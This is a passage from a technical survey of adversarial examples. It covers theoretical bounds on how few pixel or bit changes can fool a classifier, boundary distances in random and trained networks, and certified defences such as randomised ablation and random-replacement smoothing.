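Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, let every pixel range continuously from 0 to 1 and do not require the classifier to make errors. They use the corrupted-instance definition. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube of possible images, and let U be the highest probability density of real images of that class, where a uniform distribution has density 1. They prove that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or can be pushed into another class by changing at most r pixels, with probability at least

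$$1 - 2U e^{-r^2/n}$$

This follows from the same kind of concentration bound. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes, so at most 2exp(−r²/n) of the cube is more than r changes away from that region. At most 2U exp(−r²/n) of the class's probability can therefore lie that far away.

The bound then depends on U. If the images of a class were uniform over the whole cube, U would be 1, and changing 33 pixels would be enough to fool the classifier on half of them when n is 784. But if each pixel varies over only half of its range within a class, U is 2^784, and the bound gives no information until the attacker changes 654 of the 784 pixels. Black-and-white images have no volume in the continuous cube, so U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel to give such data some volume, but U is still enormous if the noise is small.

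They also note that a classifier can avoid the theorem by answering "I don't know" on all but a tiny part of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which makes the classifier less useful but does not produce a wrong label.

### Finding the error

None of this identifies which bits an attacker should flip, and flipping bits at random works badly. In the example where the errors are the strings with at most 359 ones, an attacker starting with 392 ones must flip 33 of them. If the attacker picks 33 bits at random, the chance that all of them are ones is below one in eight billion. Random flips usually change nearly as many zeros as ones, so the changes mostly cancel. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses sets of this kind to prove that any search that fixes all its queries in advance needs exponentially many.

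A search that adapts as it goes can do much better. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, give one that runs in polynomial time for any product distribution. It goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of one number, the chance that the input would be an error if all the later coordinates were random. The attacker estimates this chance by sampling. At each coordinate, the attacker does one of three things:

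1. If some value would raise the chance by at least a threshold τ, switch to the best value.
2. Otherwise, if the present value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it with one that doesn't lower it.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

The chance that the final input is an error starts at the error rate μ and ends at 0 or 1. Each change raises it by about τ, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes on average. The unchanged coordinates move the chance up and down in steps smaller than τ, which add up to about τ√n over n coordinates. To keep the chance from falling to zero, the attacker needs τ√n to be well below μ. The attacker therefore sets τ to roughly μ/√n and makes roughly √n/μ changes.

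Dividing by μ makes the bound large. With 1% error and n = 784, the proved bound for reaching half of all inputs is about 6,600 changes, which is more than the number of pixels. The bound falls below n only when the input has more than about 55,000 coordinates.

Etesami and colleagues remove this cost by measuring each step as a ratio. When the chance of an error is 1%, losing one percentage point is fatal, while gaining one doubles it, so a fixed threshold treats very different events alike. Their attacker changes a coordinate if this would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, or if the present value would divide it by at least e^λ. The chance then never falls to zero, and an ideal version of the attack that knows every chance exactly always ends in an error. Their analysis of that version gives

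$$\lambda \cdot (\text{average number of changes}) - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \leq \ln(1/\mu)$$

With the best choice of λ, the average is at most √(2n ln(1/μ)), or 85 changes for 784 coordinates and 1% error. The polynomial-time version has to estimate the probabilities, and it stops when they become too small to estimate. Its bound is still within a constant factor of the existence bound.

So computational difficulty doesn't protect a classifier in this setting. But to recognise an error, the attacker needs an unusual resource, a way to look up the true class of any string, including the random completions, which on an image task would mostly look like static. An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's answer doesn't need the true classes, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that their method covers that case too.

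### Fixed bits and bits chosen for each input

The attackers above choose which bits to flip after seeing at least part of the input. An attacker who controls a few fixed sensors, or one patch of a camera's view, has to use the same coordinates every time. Kahn, Kalai and Linial studied this problem in 1988 for balanced Boolean functions, which map n bits to 0 or 1 and give each answer on half of all strings. A coalition is a fixed set of bits whose values an attacker may set after seeing the others. Their theorem implies that every balanced function has a coalition of on the order of n/log n bits with which the attacker can force whichever answer they choose, for nearly every setting of the other bits.

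For large inputs, n/log n is much larger than √n. With a million bits and base-2 logarithms, n/log n is about 50,000 and √n is 1,000, ignoring constants. Ajtai and Linial later constructed balanced functions on which any coalition much smaller than n/(log n)² has almost no control, so fixing √n bits is not enough in general.

For simple functions, the difference between choosing the bits for each input and fixing them in advance can be small. In a majority vote among roughly 784 bits, an attacker who chooses the bits for each input can reverse 99% of votes with about 36 flips. A fixed coalition needs about 69 bits to control 99% of votes, because about half of its bits already have the value the attacker wants.

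Coin-tossing protocols are a case in between. In these protocols, n parties each send one message, and a function of the messages decides a random bit. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody describe a result by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz in which a cheater chooses each party to corrupt as the protocol runs, before seeing that party's message. By corrupting roughly √n parties, the cheater can make the outcome almost always 0 or almost always 1, but can't always choose which. Choosing targets along the way therefore gives much of the advantage, even without knowledge of the whole input.

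### Images are not random strings

Diochnos et al. and Etesami et al. both acknowledge that their theorems don't cover images or speech. Neighbouring pixels in an image depend on each other, while a uniformly random string of 784 bits looks like static. Real digits are such a small part of the cube that they can all be exceptions to a statement about most strings. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on strings with at least 425 ones, again about 1% of the cube. Half of all strings are within 33 flips of an error, as the theorem requires, but a digit drawn with 100 white pixels is 325 flips from the nearest error.

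Mahloujifar and colleagues mention one possible reply, that images might be concentrated because they are generated from a simpler distribution that is. If a smooth generator turns Gaussian random numbers into realistic images, then a small change to the random numbers makes a small change to the image, and results about Gaussians also apply to the images. This works for Euclidean distance but doesn't obviously help with Hamming distance, because a slight change to one random number can alter every pixel a little.

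Another reply is to measure concentration in real data. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a set of images that is as large as a classifier's error rate but has as few other images near it as possible. A classifier that erred only on such a set would be vulnerable only on the set and the images near it, so geometry alone doesn't force a classifier with that error rate to be more vulnerable than that. The team compared the sets it found with the best hardened classifiers of the time.

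| Data and permitted change | Size of the set found | Size including nearby images | Hardened classifier's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, every pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length up to 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, every pixel by up to 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the classifier is close to the estimated limit. In the other two, concentration accounts for only part of the vulnerability. The gap between those two classifiers and the limit doesn't prove that much better classifiers can be trained, because a set with few neighbours might not match the errors of any classifier that a training algorithm could find. The measurements also don't cover Hamming distance, so they don't show how concentrated real images are when an attacker changes a few pixels completely.

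*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such estimates ignore the labels, which it argues are essential for finding the real limits. Isoperimetry can also apply to the classifier instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial inputs. This replaces the assumption of random inputs with an assumption about the weights.

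A further objection is that a person would notice the changes, since thirty-three flips in a 784-pixel digit alter about 4% of the image. The theory seems to imply that the changes would be less visible in larger images, because 1.17√n is 1,170 pixels in a one-megapixel image, or about 0.1%. Shafahi and colleagues also show that sparse changes to a photograph can be hidden in a textured area such as grass.

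However, this result depends on the pixels being independent. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They prove that the Euclidean change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b, as does the Euclidean length of the image, so the larger images are no easier to attack in principle. Flips on black-and-white digits behave similarly. If a classifier takes a majority vote within each block, an attacker has to flip at least half a block to change one original pixel. The number of flips needed therefore grows in proportion to n rather than √n, and the altered share of the image doesn't shrink.

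In their experiments, ordinary networks did become easier to fool as the digit images got larger. The cause must be the networks or their training, since the underlying limit had not changed. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also far more vulnerable than networks trained on enlarged digits with almost the same number of input coordinates (3,072 against 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

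The theorems about errors are untargeted, so they don't guarantee that an attacker can reach a particular wrong class. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that concentration can also give targeted attacks, by expanding the target class instead of the set of errors. If the target class fills 10% of the cube of 784-bit strings, half of all strings are within 18 flips of it and 99% are within about 51. But a class can be much smaller. If a classifier outputs "3" only for strings within 100 flips of one image, a typical random string is 292 flips away from that class.

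Finally, people read digits reliably, though not perfectly. The theorems apply to any imperfect classifier, including a person, so a defender of this view can reply that people have errors nearby too and that nobody has a good way to search for them. Diochnos and colleagues cite work in which altered images fooled people who had only a short time to look. This reply may be right, but if the same bound applies to people and networks, something else must explain why networks fail where people don't. Something else must also explain the size of the effect, because the greedy search described earlier fooled a network on most digits with seven flips or fewer, while the geometry of the cube only guarantees an error within 33 flips of half of all random strings.

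## The view that the distance depends on the network and its training

A majority vote among roughly 784 bits and a parity check, which tests whether the number of ones is odd, both split the possible strings evenly between two answers. An attacker needs about 12 flips on average to reverse the majority vote, but any single flip reverses the parity check. By Harper's inequality, no even split has a larger average distance to the boundary than the majority vote, and changing any classifier's answer takes at least one flip. Geometry alone therefore doesn't determine where a neural network falls between 1 and 12. De Palma and colleagues calculated the distance for networks with random weights, then measured it after training.

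### The typical distance for a random network

The calculation covers ReLU networks with wide layers, a single output φ, and independent Gaussian weights and biases, which is roughly how networks start out before training. The sign of φ decides between two classes, and each input bit is −1 or +1. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for large n, the average distance from any given string to the nearest string with the other answer is at least

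$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

where the average is over random networks. This gives 4.33 flips for 784 bits and 107 for a million bits. The distance grows with the size of the input, but as a share of the bits it falls, from about 0.55% to 0.01%. An attacker who flips bits in a random order needs far more flips, a number proportional to n.

The average distance for a majority vote, the best possible even split, is about √(n/2π) when n is large. The average distance for a typical random network is smaller only by a factor of √(ln n), which is 2.6 for 784 bits.

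Most functions on bits do not behave this way. Suppose we set the answer for each of the 2^n strings by a separate toss of a fair coin. Each of a string's n neighbours then has the other answer with probability one half, so the chance that none of them does is 1/2^n, and the nearest change is almost always one flip away. Random flips take two attempts on average to change the answer. Random weights therefore produce a very unusual selection of functions. They almost never produce parity, even though a short program can compute it, because its answer changes with every flip.

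### Why chosen flips add up faster than random ones

The proof approximates the output φ as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Each unit sums many independent random contributions from the previous layer, so by the central limit theorem its values on several inputs are nearly jointly Gaussian when the layers are wide. The approximation becomes exact as the layer widths go to infinity. Under it, the variances and correlations of the outputs are enough to determine their joint distribution.

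For two strings that differ in h bits, the correlation between their outputs depends only on h/n, and in a ReLU network it is at least 1 − 2h/n. With 784 bits, one flip leaves a correlation of at least 0.997. If the units are chosen so that φ has a standard deviation of 1, a single flip changes φ by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of at most 2/√n, or 0.07. De Palma and colleagues use this for a rough derivation of both results:

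1. Random flips add up like the steps of a random walk. After h flips, the change in φ has a standard deviation of about 2√(h/n). This matches the typical size of φ, which is 1, when h is n/4.
2. An attacker who chooses the flips can take the best of the n available. The largest of n independent Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean, so the best flip moves φ towards zero by about √(8 ln n / n), or 0.26 for 784 bits.
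3. Chosen flips all push in the same direction, so h of them move φ by h times that amount. The sign changes when h is about √(n/(8 ln n)), or 3.8 flips for 784 bits.

This derivation treats the changes from different flips as independent, which isn't quite right, but its constant of 1/√8 (0.354) is close to the theorem's 1/√(2π) (0.399).

The full proof counts strings instead. If φ is z on the original string, the chance that a particular string h flips away has the opposite sign is roughly exp(−z²n/(8h)). There are many strings at that distance, and the number grows quickly with h. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of strings with the other answer, which is close to zero when h is below

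$$\frac{|z|}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}$$

and enormous when h is above it. Averaging over z gives the formula in the theorem. An expected number close to zero means that there is almost certainly no such string, so the lower bound is solid. A large expected number is weaker evidence that one exists, because a few unusual networks could account for most of the strings. Experiments have to show that the true distance isn't much larger.

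The distance is proportional to |z|, which measures the network's confidence, so individual distances vary widely around the average of 4.33 flips. According to the formula, about 15% of random 784-bit strings are within one bit flip of the boundary.

The choice of network also affects the constant. These numbers are for ReLU networks without bias terms, and adding random biases moves the boundary further away. With tanh instead of ReLU, the distance still grows like √(n/ln n), but the constant can shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

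### Tests on random networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the formula on random networks with two hidden layers of n units each, generating 1,000 networks for each input size. On each network they ran the same kind of greedy search as in the black-and-white digit experiment, starting from a random string. From about 100 bits upwards, the average distance was close to 0.405√(n/ln n), and the constant was within 1.5% of the predicted 0.399. Random flipping took about n/3 flips to change the classification, somewhat more than the rough estimate of n/4. For 784 bits, that is about 260 random flips, compared with four or five flips chosen by the greedy search.

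A greedy search can miss a shorter route, so they also searched exhaustively where the inputs were small enough. The table gives the share of strings found at each distance.

| Distance | 50 bits, exhaustive | 50 bits, greedy | 100 bits, exhaustive | 100 bits, greedy | 150 bits, exhaustive | 150 bits, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | 45.4% | 45.2% | 38.3% | 35.8% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
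| 2 flips | 28.0% | 28.8% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| 3 flips | 14.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| 4 flips | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 11.1% | 14.7% | 16.4% |

Greedy search can't miss a string one flip away, because it tries every bit, so the differences in the "1 flip" row must arise because the two searches used different random networks. For 100 and 150 bits, the greedy search finds slightly more strings at five flips or more, which may mean it sometimes overshoots. The effect is small at these sizes, but nobody ran the exhaustive check at 784 bits.

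### What training changes

No theorem can guarantee a distant boundary for every trained network. De Palma and colleagues point out that if a network is trained to copy the last bit of its input, flipping that bit changes the classification of any input. They expect boundaries to be farther away for tasks with noisy data, because typical networks with distant boundaries can solve such tasks, and training is more likely to find one of these than a rare network with a nearby boundary.

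To test this, they turned MNIST digits into 784 bits and trained 400 two-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. On random strings, the greedy search still needed close to 4.33 flips. Correctly classified test images were further from the boundary, at an average of 10.47 flips across 20 such networks, while misclassified ones were only 2.30 flips away. For training images, the averages were 10.61 and 1.42 respectively.

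Training more than doubled the distance around the digits but left it almost unchanged around random strings, which the network never had to classify. This limits what we can infer about images from a theorem about random strings. However, the greedy search gives only upper bounds on the distance, and some digits may change class after far fewer flips than the average of ten. The distance also depends on the task, and these networks had only two classes to choose from.

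Training can also bring the boundary closer. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) compared random and trained residual networks (networks in which some connections skip layers) on real-valued images. They measured L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. On MNIST, training hardly changed the distance for real digits but reduced it for random images. On CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two groups, it reduced the distance by a factor of about three for both real and random images.

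De Palma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. MNIST digits share a plain background and fill the frame similarly, which makes it easier to place them far from a boundary. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so they may have relied on noise-like signals. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that the same architecture can be more or less fragile depending on the data.

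### Why surviving noise proves little

A random network on 784 bits typically survives a couple of hundred random flips but not five chosen ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for Euclidean distance. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance ε, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the input. The chance that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

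$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary moves the input towards it. In high dimensions that part is usually a tiny fraction of the noise, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, random noise five times as long as the smallest attack would cross a flat boundary with probability below one in 10^27.

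Real networks tolerate random noise well, though not perfectly. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found small adversarial changes for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. At least one perturbation changed the network's answer for 2.6% of the images when the noise was up to five times as long as the attack, and for 41% when it was up to ten times as long. On ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 coordinates, noise up to ten times as long as the attack changed the answer for 2.5% of the vulnerable images in one standard network and 1.4% in another.

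Even 2.6% is far more than the flat-boundary formula predicts. The attack may have missed the nearest point of the boundary, in which case the noise was longer relative to the true distance than it seemed. Or the boundary may be close in many directions at once, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them too. This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial inputs sit in isolated pockets. Random noise still mostly misses these directions, because they span at most 50 of the 3,072 input dimensions.

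Sutton and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random noise added. Even large amounts of noise did not make the networks much less vulnerable to attack, and accuracy fell sharply.

### Euclidean theorems about random networks

Other studies of similar random networks seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that most of them are fragile. Daniely and Schacham prove that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, an attacker can usually change the answer with a Euclidean change of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. If the input has length √n, the size of the output is usually at most about √(ln n), while its gradient stays above a fixed size everywhere near the input. Moving a distance of about √(ln n) along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign.

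Later results removed most of the restrictions on the architecture. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow a wide range of layer widths and show that one step along the gradient is enough, because a random network of fixed depth behaves almost like a random linear function near any given input. They also show that if the number of layers grows polynomially with n, a random ReLU network can be almost constant, with no boundary nearby to cross. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extends the existence result to convolutional networks of fixed depth and any width, but gives no method for finding the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that a single gradient step finds it, and lowers the distance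 to order ‖x‖/√n, which is essentially the smallest possible. Its proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and layers that don't widen too much.

The disagreement is mostly about what to call robust. De Palma and colleagues prove that a random network's boundary is at least about ‖x‖/√n from the input x, up to logarithmic factors, and the other theorems put it at most about that far away. This distance is close to the largest that geometry allows, but it is a small fraction of the input's length ‖x‖.

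The upper bounds don't apply directly to bit flips. For a random linear function of 784 bits, each −1 or +1, scaled so that the output has a standard deviation of 1, the average Euclidean distance to the boundary is about 0.8. This is less than the length of a single flip, 2, but moving that distance changes each bit by only about 0.03 on average, and rounding the bits back to −1 or +1 undoes the change. An attacker limited to flips can change the output by at most twice the largest weight with each flip, and needs about √(n/ln n) flips for n bits. The gradient still shows which bits to flip, provided that the network stays nearly linear over the distance the flips cover, which is longer than the Euclidean proofs require.

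Daniely and Schacham give a linear example in which flipping a few bits cannot change the classification. Every weight is at most 1/√n in size, and the input's score is at least 1. Each flip changes the score by at most 2/√n, so an attacker needs at least √n/2 flips, or 14 for 784 bits. If the inputs were unbounded real numbers, changing a single coordinate with a nonzero weight would be enough.

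Lower bounds in L1 distance do carry over to Hamming distance, because flipping h bits changes the input by 2h in L1 distance. The 2021 theorem of De Palma and colleagues therefore implies that most random networks withstand a number of flips that grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. It covers convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections, which the earlier theorem about bit strings does not. Its constants are very loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. Even for a fully connected network, the bound guarantees with probability one half that no single flip changes the classification only when the input has more than a million bits, so it guarantees nothing for an MNIST digit.

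### Does training create the problem?

The dimpled manifold model described earlier attributes adversarial inputs to training, which first brings the boundary close to the surface that natural images lie on and then forms dimples in it. Shamir and colleagues reason that training tests the network only on that surface, so the score can change steeply in the many directions leading off it. This makes the classes easier to separate, because shallow dimples are enough. The attacker's step across the boundary is then nearly perpendicular to the surface, which would explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise rather than features of the target class.

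The model could also explain a strange result from Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images so that one network misclassified them, for example cats as guacamole, and then trained a second network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. According to Shamir and colleagues, the altered images lie just across the first network's boundary, so fitting their wrong labels bends the second network's boundary into nearly the same shape as the first's. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed the result to features that predict the class but that people can't see. The two explanations may be compatible.

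The two phases are easy to see in two- and three-dimensional examples, where Shamir and colleagues could draw the boundary as it moved. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that this distance was already small before training began. The theorems about random networks predict this, and it weakens the case that the boundary is close to the images because of clinging. On binary MNIST digits, training moved the boundary further away in Hamming distance. The CIFAR-10 results of De Palma and colleagues fit the model better, because training brought the boundary closer.

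The model also can't explain all adversarial inputs as departures from the image surface. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that some lie on the surface, where they look like ordinary generalisation errors. Shamir and colleagues suggest that training with random noise should deepen the dimples much as adversarial training does, but Sutton and colleagues found little benefit from noise in their experiments. The model doesn't yet explain why changes made to fool one network often fool another with a different architecture and training set.

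Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different cause. They studied the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only about 20. A region with so many dimensions is likely to pass close to any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

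The way the dimension is measured weakens the evidence from this correlation. Salvatore and colleagues find points in the region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network becomes confident. If a slight adjustment is enough for a fragile network, the points keep nearly all the variation of the noise, so the measured dimension is high. The dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is fooled, rather than explain it.

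The broader claim that training matters has more direct support. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected Euclidean distances to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. When networks had the same architecture, adversarial training clearly changed the boundary, moving it away from the images and making it flatter.

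## The view that noise and voting protect a classifier

A network that withstands random noise isn't necessarily safe, but a defender can use noise to build a safer classifier from it. In randomised smoothing, an ordinary network (the base classifier) classifies many randomly altered copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. The base classifier may be just as fragile as before, but an attacker has to change the result of the vote, and changing a few coordinates can shift only a limited share of the votes.

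That share depends on the noise, not on the network, so we can calculate it without looking inside the network. This avoids the difficulty that limited exact methods to small networks. The resulting guarantee holds for any base classifier and covers every attack within the stated number of changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It also doesn't require the inputs to be random strings.

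### Hiding most of the input

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make each copy by keeping k randomly chosen pixels out of n and replacing the others with a symbol that means "no information". They call this ablation. With n = 784 and k = 45, the base classifier sees about 6% of the pixels in each copy of a digit.

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to a copy of the original image, so the base classifier gives it the same answer as before. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the kept pixels, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid all the changed ones. The share of copies that the attacker touches is therefore

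$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the worst case, all the touched copies switch their votes from the correct class to a single rival, so the correct class loses a share Δ of the votes. If it started with more than 1/2 + Δ, it still has a majority. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so the certificate covers bits, grey levels and even the unbounded real values that Shamir and colleagues allow. The copies don't have to be random either, and deterministic versions vote over a fixed set.

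For n = 784 and k = 45, a single pixel appears in 5.7% of the copies. Changing eight pixels affects 38% of the copies, so the correct class needs about 88% of the votes to be safe. Changing eleven affects 48% and raises the requirement to 98%. Changing twelve affects 51%, which would raise it above 100%, so even a unanimous vote can't certify an input against twelve changed pixels at this setting.

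A rough formula for this ceiling comes from treating the changed pixels as independent. Each one is missing from a copy with probability 1 − k/n, so all r are missing with probability of about exp(−rk/n). This has to be more than one half, which gives

$$r < \frac{n}{k} \ln 2$$

or 12.1 for k = 45, slightly above the exact limit of 11.

The concentration theorems apply to smoothed classifiers too, so the √n of the geometric view still holds even though the ceiling grows in proportion to n when k is fixed. If a smoothed classifier splits the 784-bit strings evenly between two classes, at most 2% of them can have a certified radius of 33, however small k is. On most random strings, the vote must be too close for a large certificate. Smoothing can help only on inputs where the vote is lopsided, and images of digits can be among them because they are such a tiny part of the cube.

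With more than two classes, requiring a majority is stricter than necessary. The correct class is also safe if it leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, because the attacker can move at most a share Δ of the votes from one to the other. If the correct class has 60% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%, the majority rule certifies one pixel at k = 45, while the rule based on the lead certifies four.

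### What ablation guarantees on images

Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on ablated images, with the same k they use later. They encode a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), so that hidden pixels are distinct from black or white ones. Filling hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images instead reduced the median certified radius on MNIST only from 8 to 7, probably because few real pixels have exactly that shade.

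The next table gives their results on MNIST for several values of k. The last column is the exact ceiling from the formula for Δ. The median counts misclassified images as having no certificate.

| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
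| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

The ceiling is high with few pixels, but the base classifier is wrong too often to build up a large majority. Using many pixels makes the votes nearly unanimous and puts the median one short of the ceiling, but the ceiling is lower. The best compromise is k = 40 or 45, where at least half of the test images withstand any change to eight pixels.

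Levine and Feizi tested 400 images, each 224 by 224 pixels, from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best median certified radius was 16 pixels, at k = 1,000. Only 61% of the images were classified correctly, which lowers the median. Among those, the median was 33 pixels out of a possible 34. The medians for correctly classified images were also near the maximum at k = 500 (63 out of 69) and k = 2,000 (16 out of 17). So when the classifier is right, its vote is usually close to unanimous. A better base classifier could therefore hardly raise these radii, and certifying more pixels would require hiding more of the image.

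On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the best median was 7 pixels. At k = 75, the base classifier was right on 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images. It had memorised the training set even though it was almost never trained on the same ablation twice, so better training might help.

Ablation guarantees robustness to a median of eight changed pixels on MNIST, which is not a large number. Levine and Feizi point out that a standard attack fools an unprotected network after a median of nine, so ablation guarantees roughly the robustness that an ordinary network only appears to have. But the nine is an upper bound on the ordinary network's robustness, while the eight is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's. When they ran the same attack on the smoothed classifier, it needed a median of 31 pixels, counting a refusal to answer as a success for the attacker. They tried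 it on only 275 images, and it was a black-box attack, which uses the classifier's outputs without access to its internals. A stronger attack might need fewer than 31 pixels.

### Replacing values instead of hiding them

A few months earlier, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had derived certificates for a different kind of noise, in which each coordinate keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise switches at random to one of the other possible values. In a binary image, this noise flips each bit with a fixed probability.

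Counting touched copies no longer works, because any copy could have come from either the original or the attacked image, though one is a more likely source than the other. Lee and colleagues therefore consider every base classifier that gives the correct class a certain share of the votes on the original, and find the one that gives it the fewest votes on the attacked image. This worst classifier votes correctly on the copies that are most likely to have come from the original rather than the attacked image.

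Take two changed bits and a flip probability of 0.2. The bits that the attacker left alone behave the same way in both images, so they cancel out of the comparison. That leaves three groups of copies:

| In the copy, the two changed bits | Probability from the original | Probability from the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| both match the original | 64% | 4% |
| one matches the original | 32% | 32% |
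| neither matches the original | 4% | 64% |

Suppose the correct class has 97% of the votes on the original image. In the worst case, these votes fill the first and second groups, which together hold 96%, and the remaining 1% covers a quarter of the third. On the attacked image, the correct class then gets 4% + 32% + a quarter of 64%, or 52%, and still wins. The break-even share on the original image is 96.875% for two flips, 87.5% for one and 99.2% for three.

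*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a fixed budget with the best-value items first and taking only part of the last one if necessary. The underlying result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from 1933, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

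Flipping each of 784 bits with probability 0.2 changes about 157 bits in each copy, yet if the base classifier gets 97% of these copies right, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to withstand only two chosen flips. Unlike ablation, random replacement has no hard limit on the number of changes it can guarantee against, because any input can produce any copy. But the share of copies that the base classifier must get right approaches 100% so quickly that the lack of a limit makes little difference.

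Lee and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits rounded to black and white. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius, was 92.1% for one flip, 77.4% for two, 52.4% for four and 9.7% for seven. They then searched every possible change of one or two bits and found that the smoothed classifier withstood any single flip on 95.4% of the images and any two flips on 92.6%. The certificate was nearly exact at one flip but understated robustness by about 15 percentage points at two. The certificate must hold even for the worst base classifier with the observed share of votes, and a trained network is evidently not that classifier. Certificates that use more information can be tighter. For example, Lee and colleagues can compute exact radii for decision trees that use each bit at most once.

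Levine and Feizi compare the two kinds of noise by median certified radius. On MNIST the radius is 8 with ablation and 4 with Lee and colleagues' noise, and on ImageNet it is 16 and 1. These figures aren't quite comparable. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues count a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so their radius of 1 covers a change to only one colour value, and the real gap is wider. On MNIST, they used black-and-white digits.

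The gap probably arises because ablation shows the base classifier which pixels are original, while random replacement makes false values look just like true ones. Levine and Feizi estimate the effect for images of ImageNet size, assuming for simplicity that all colour values are equally likely. They set both methods to certify one changed value from the same share of votes, which means each keeps about a tenth of the values. An ablated copy then carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a randomly replaced one about 51,000.

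### Inputs that are mostly zeros

Neither method suits data that is mostly zeros. A graph with N nodes has N² possible links, and almost all of them are absent. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes. Flipping each entry of its link table with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 false links, or 28 per node, when the average node has six real ones. That much noise would hide the graph's real structure, but with a lower probability the methods could certify almost nothing.

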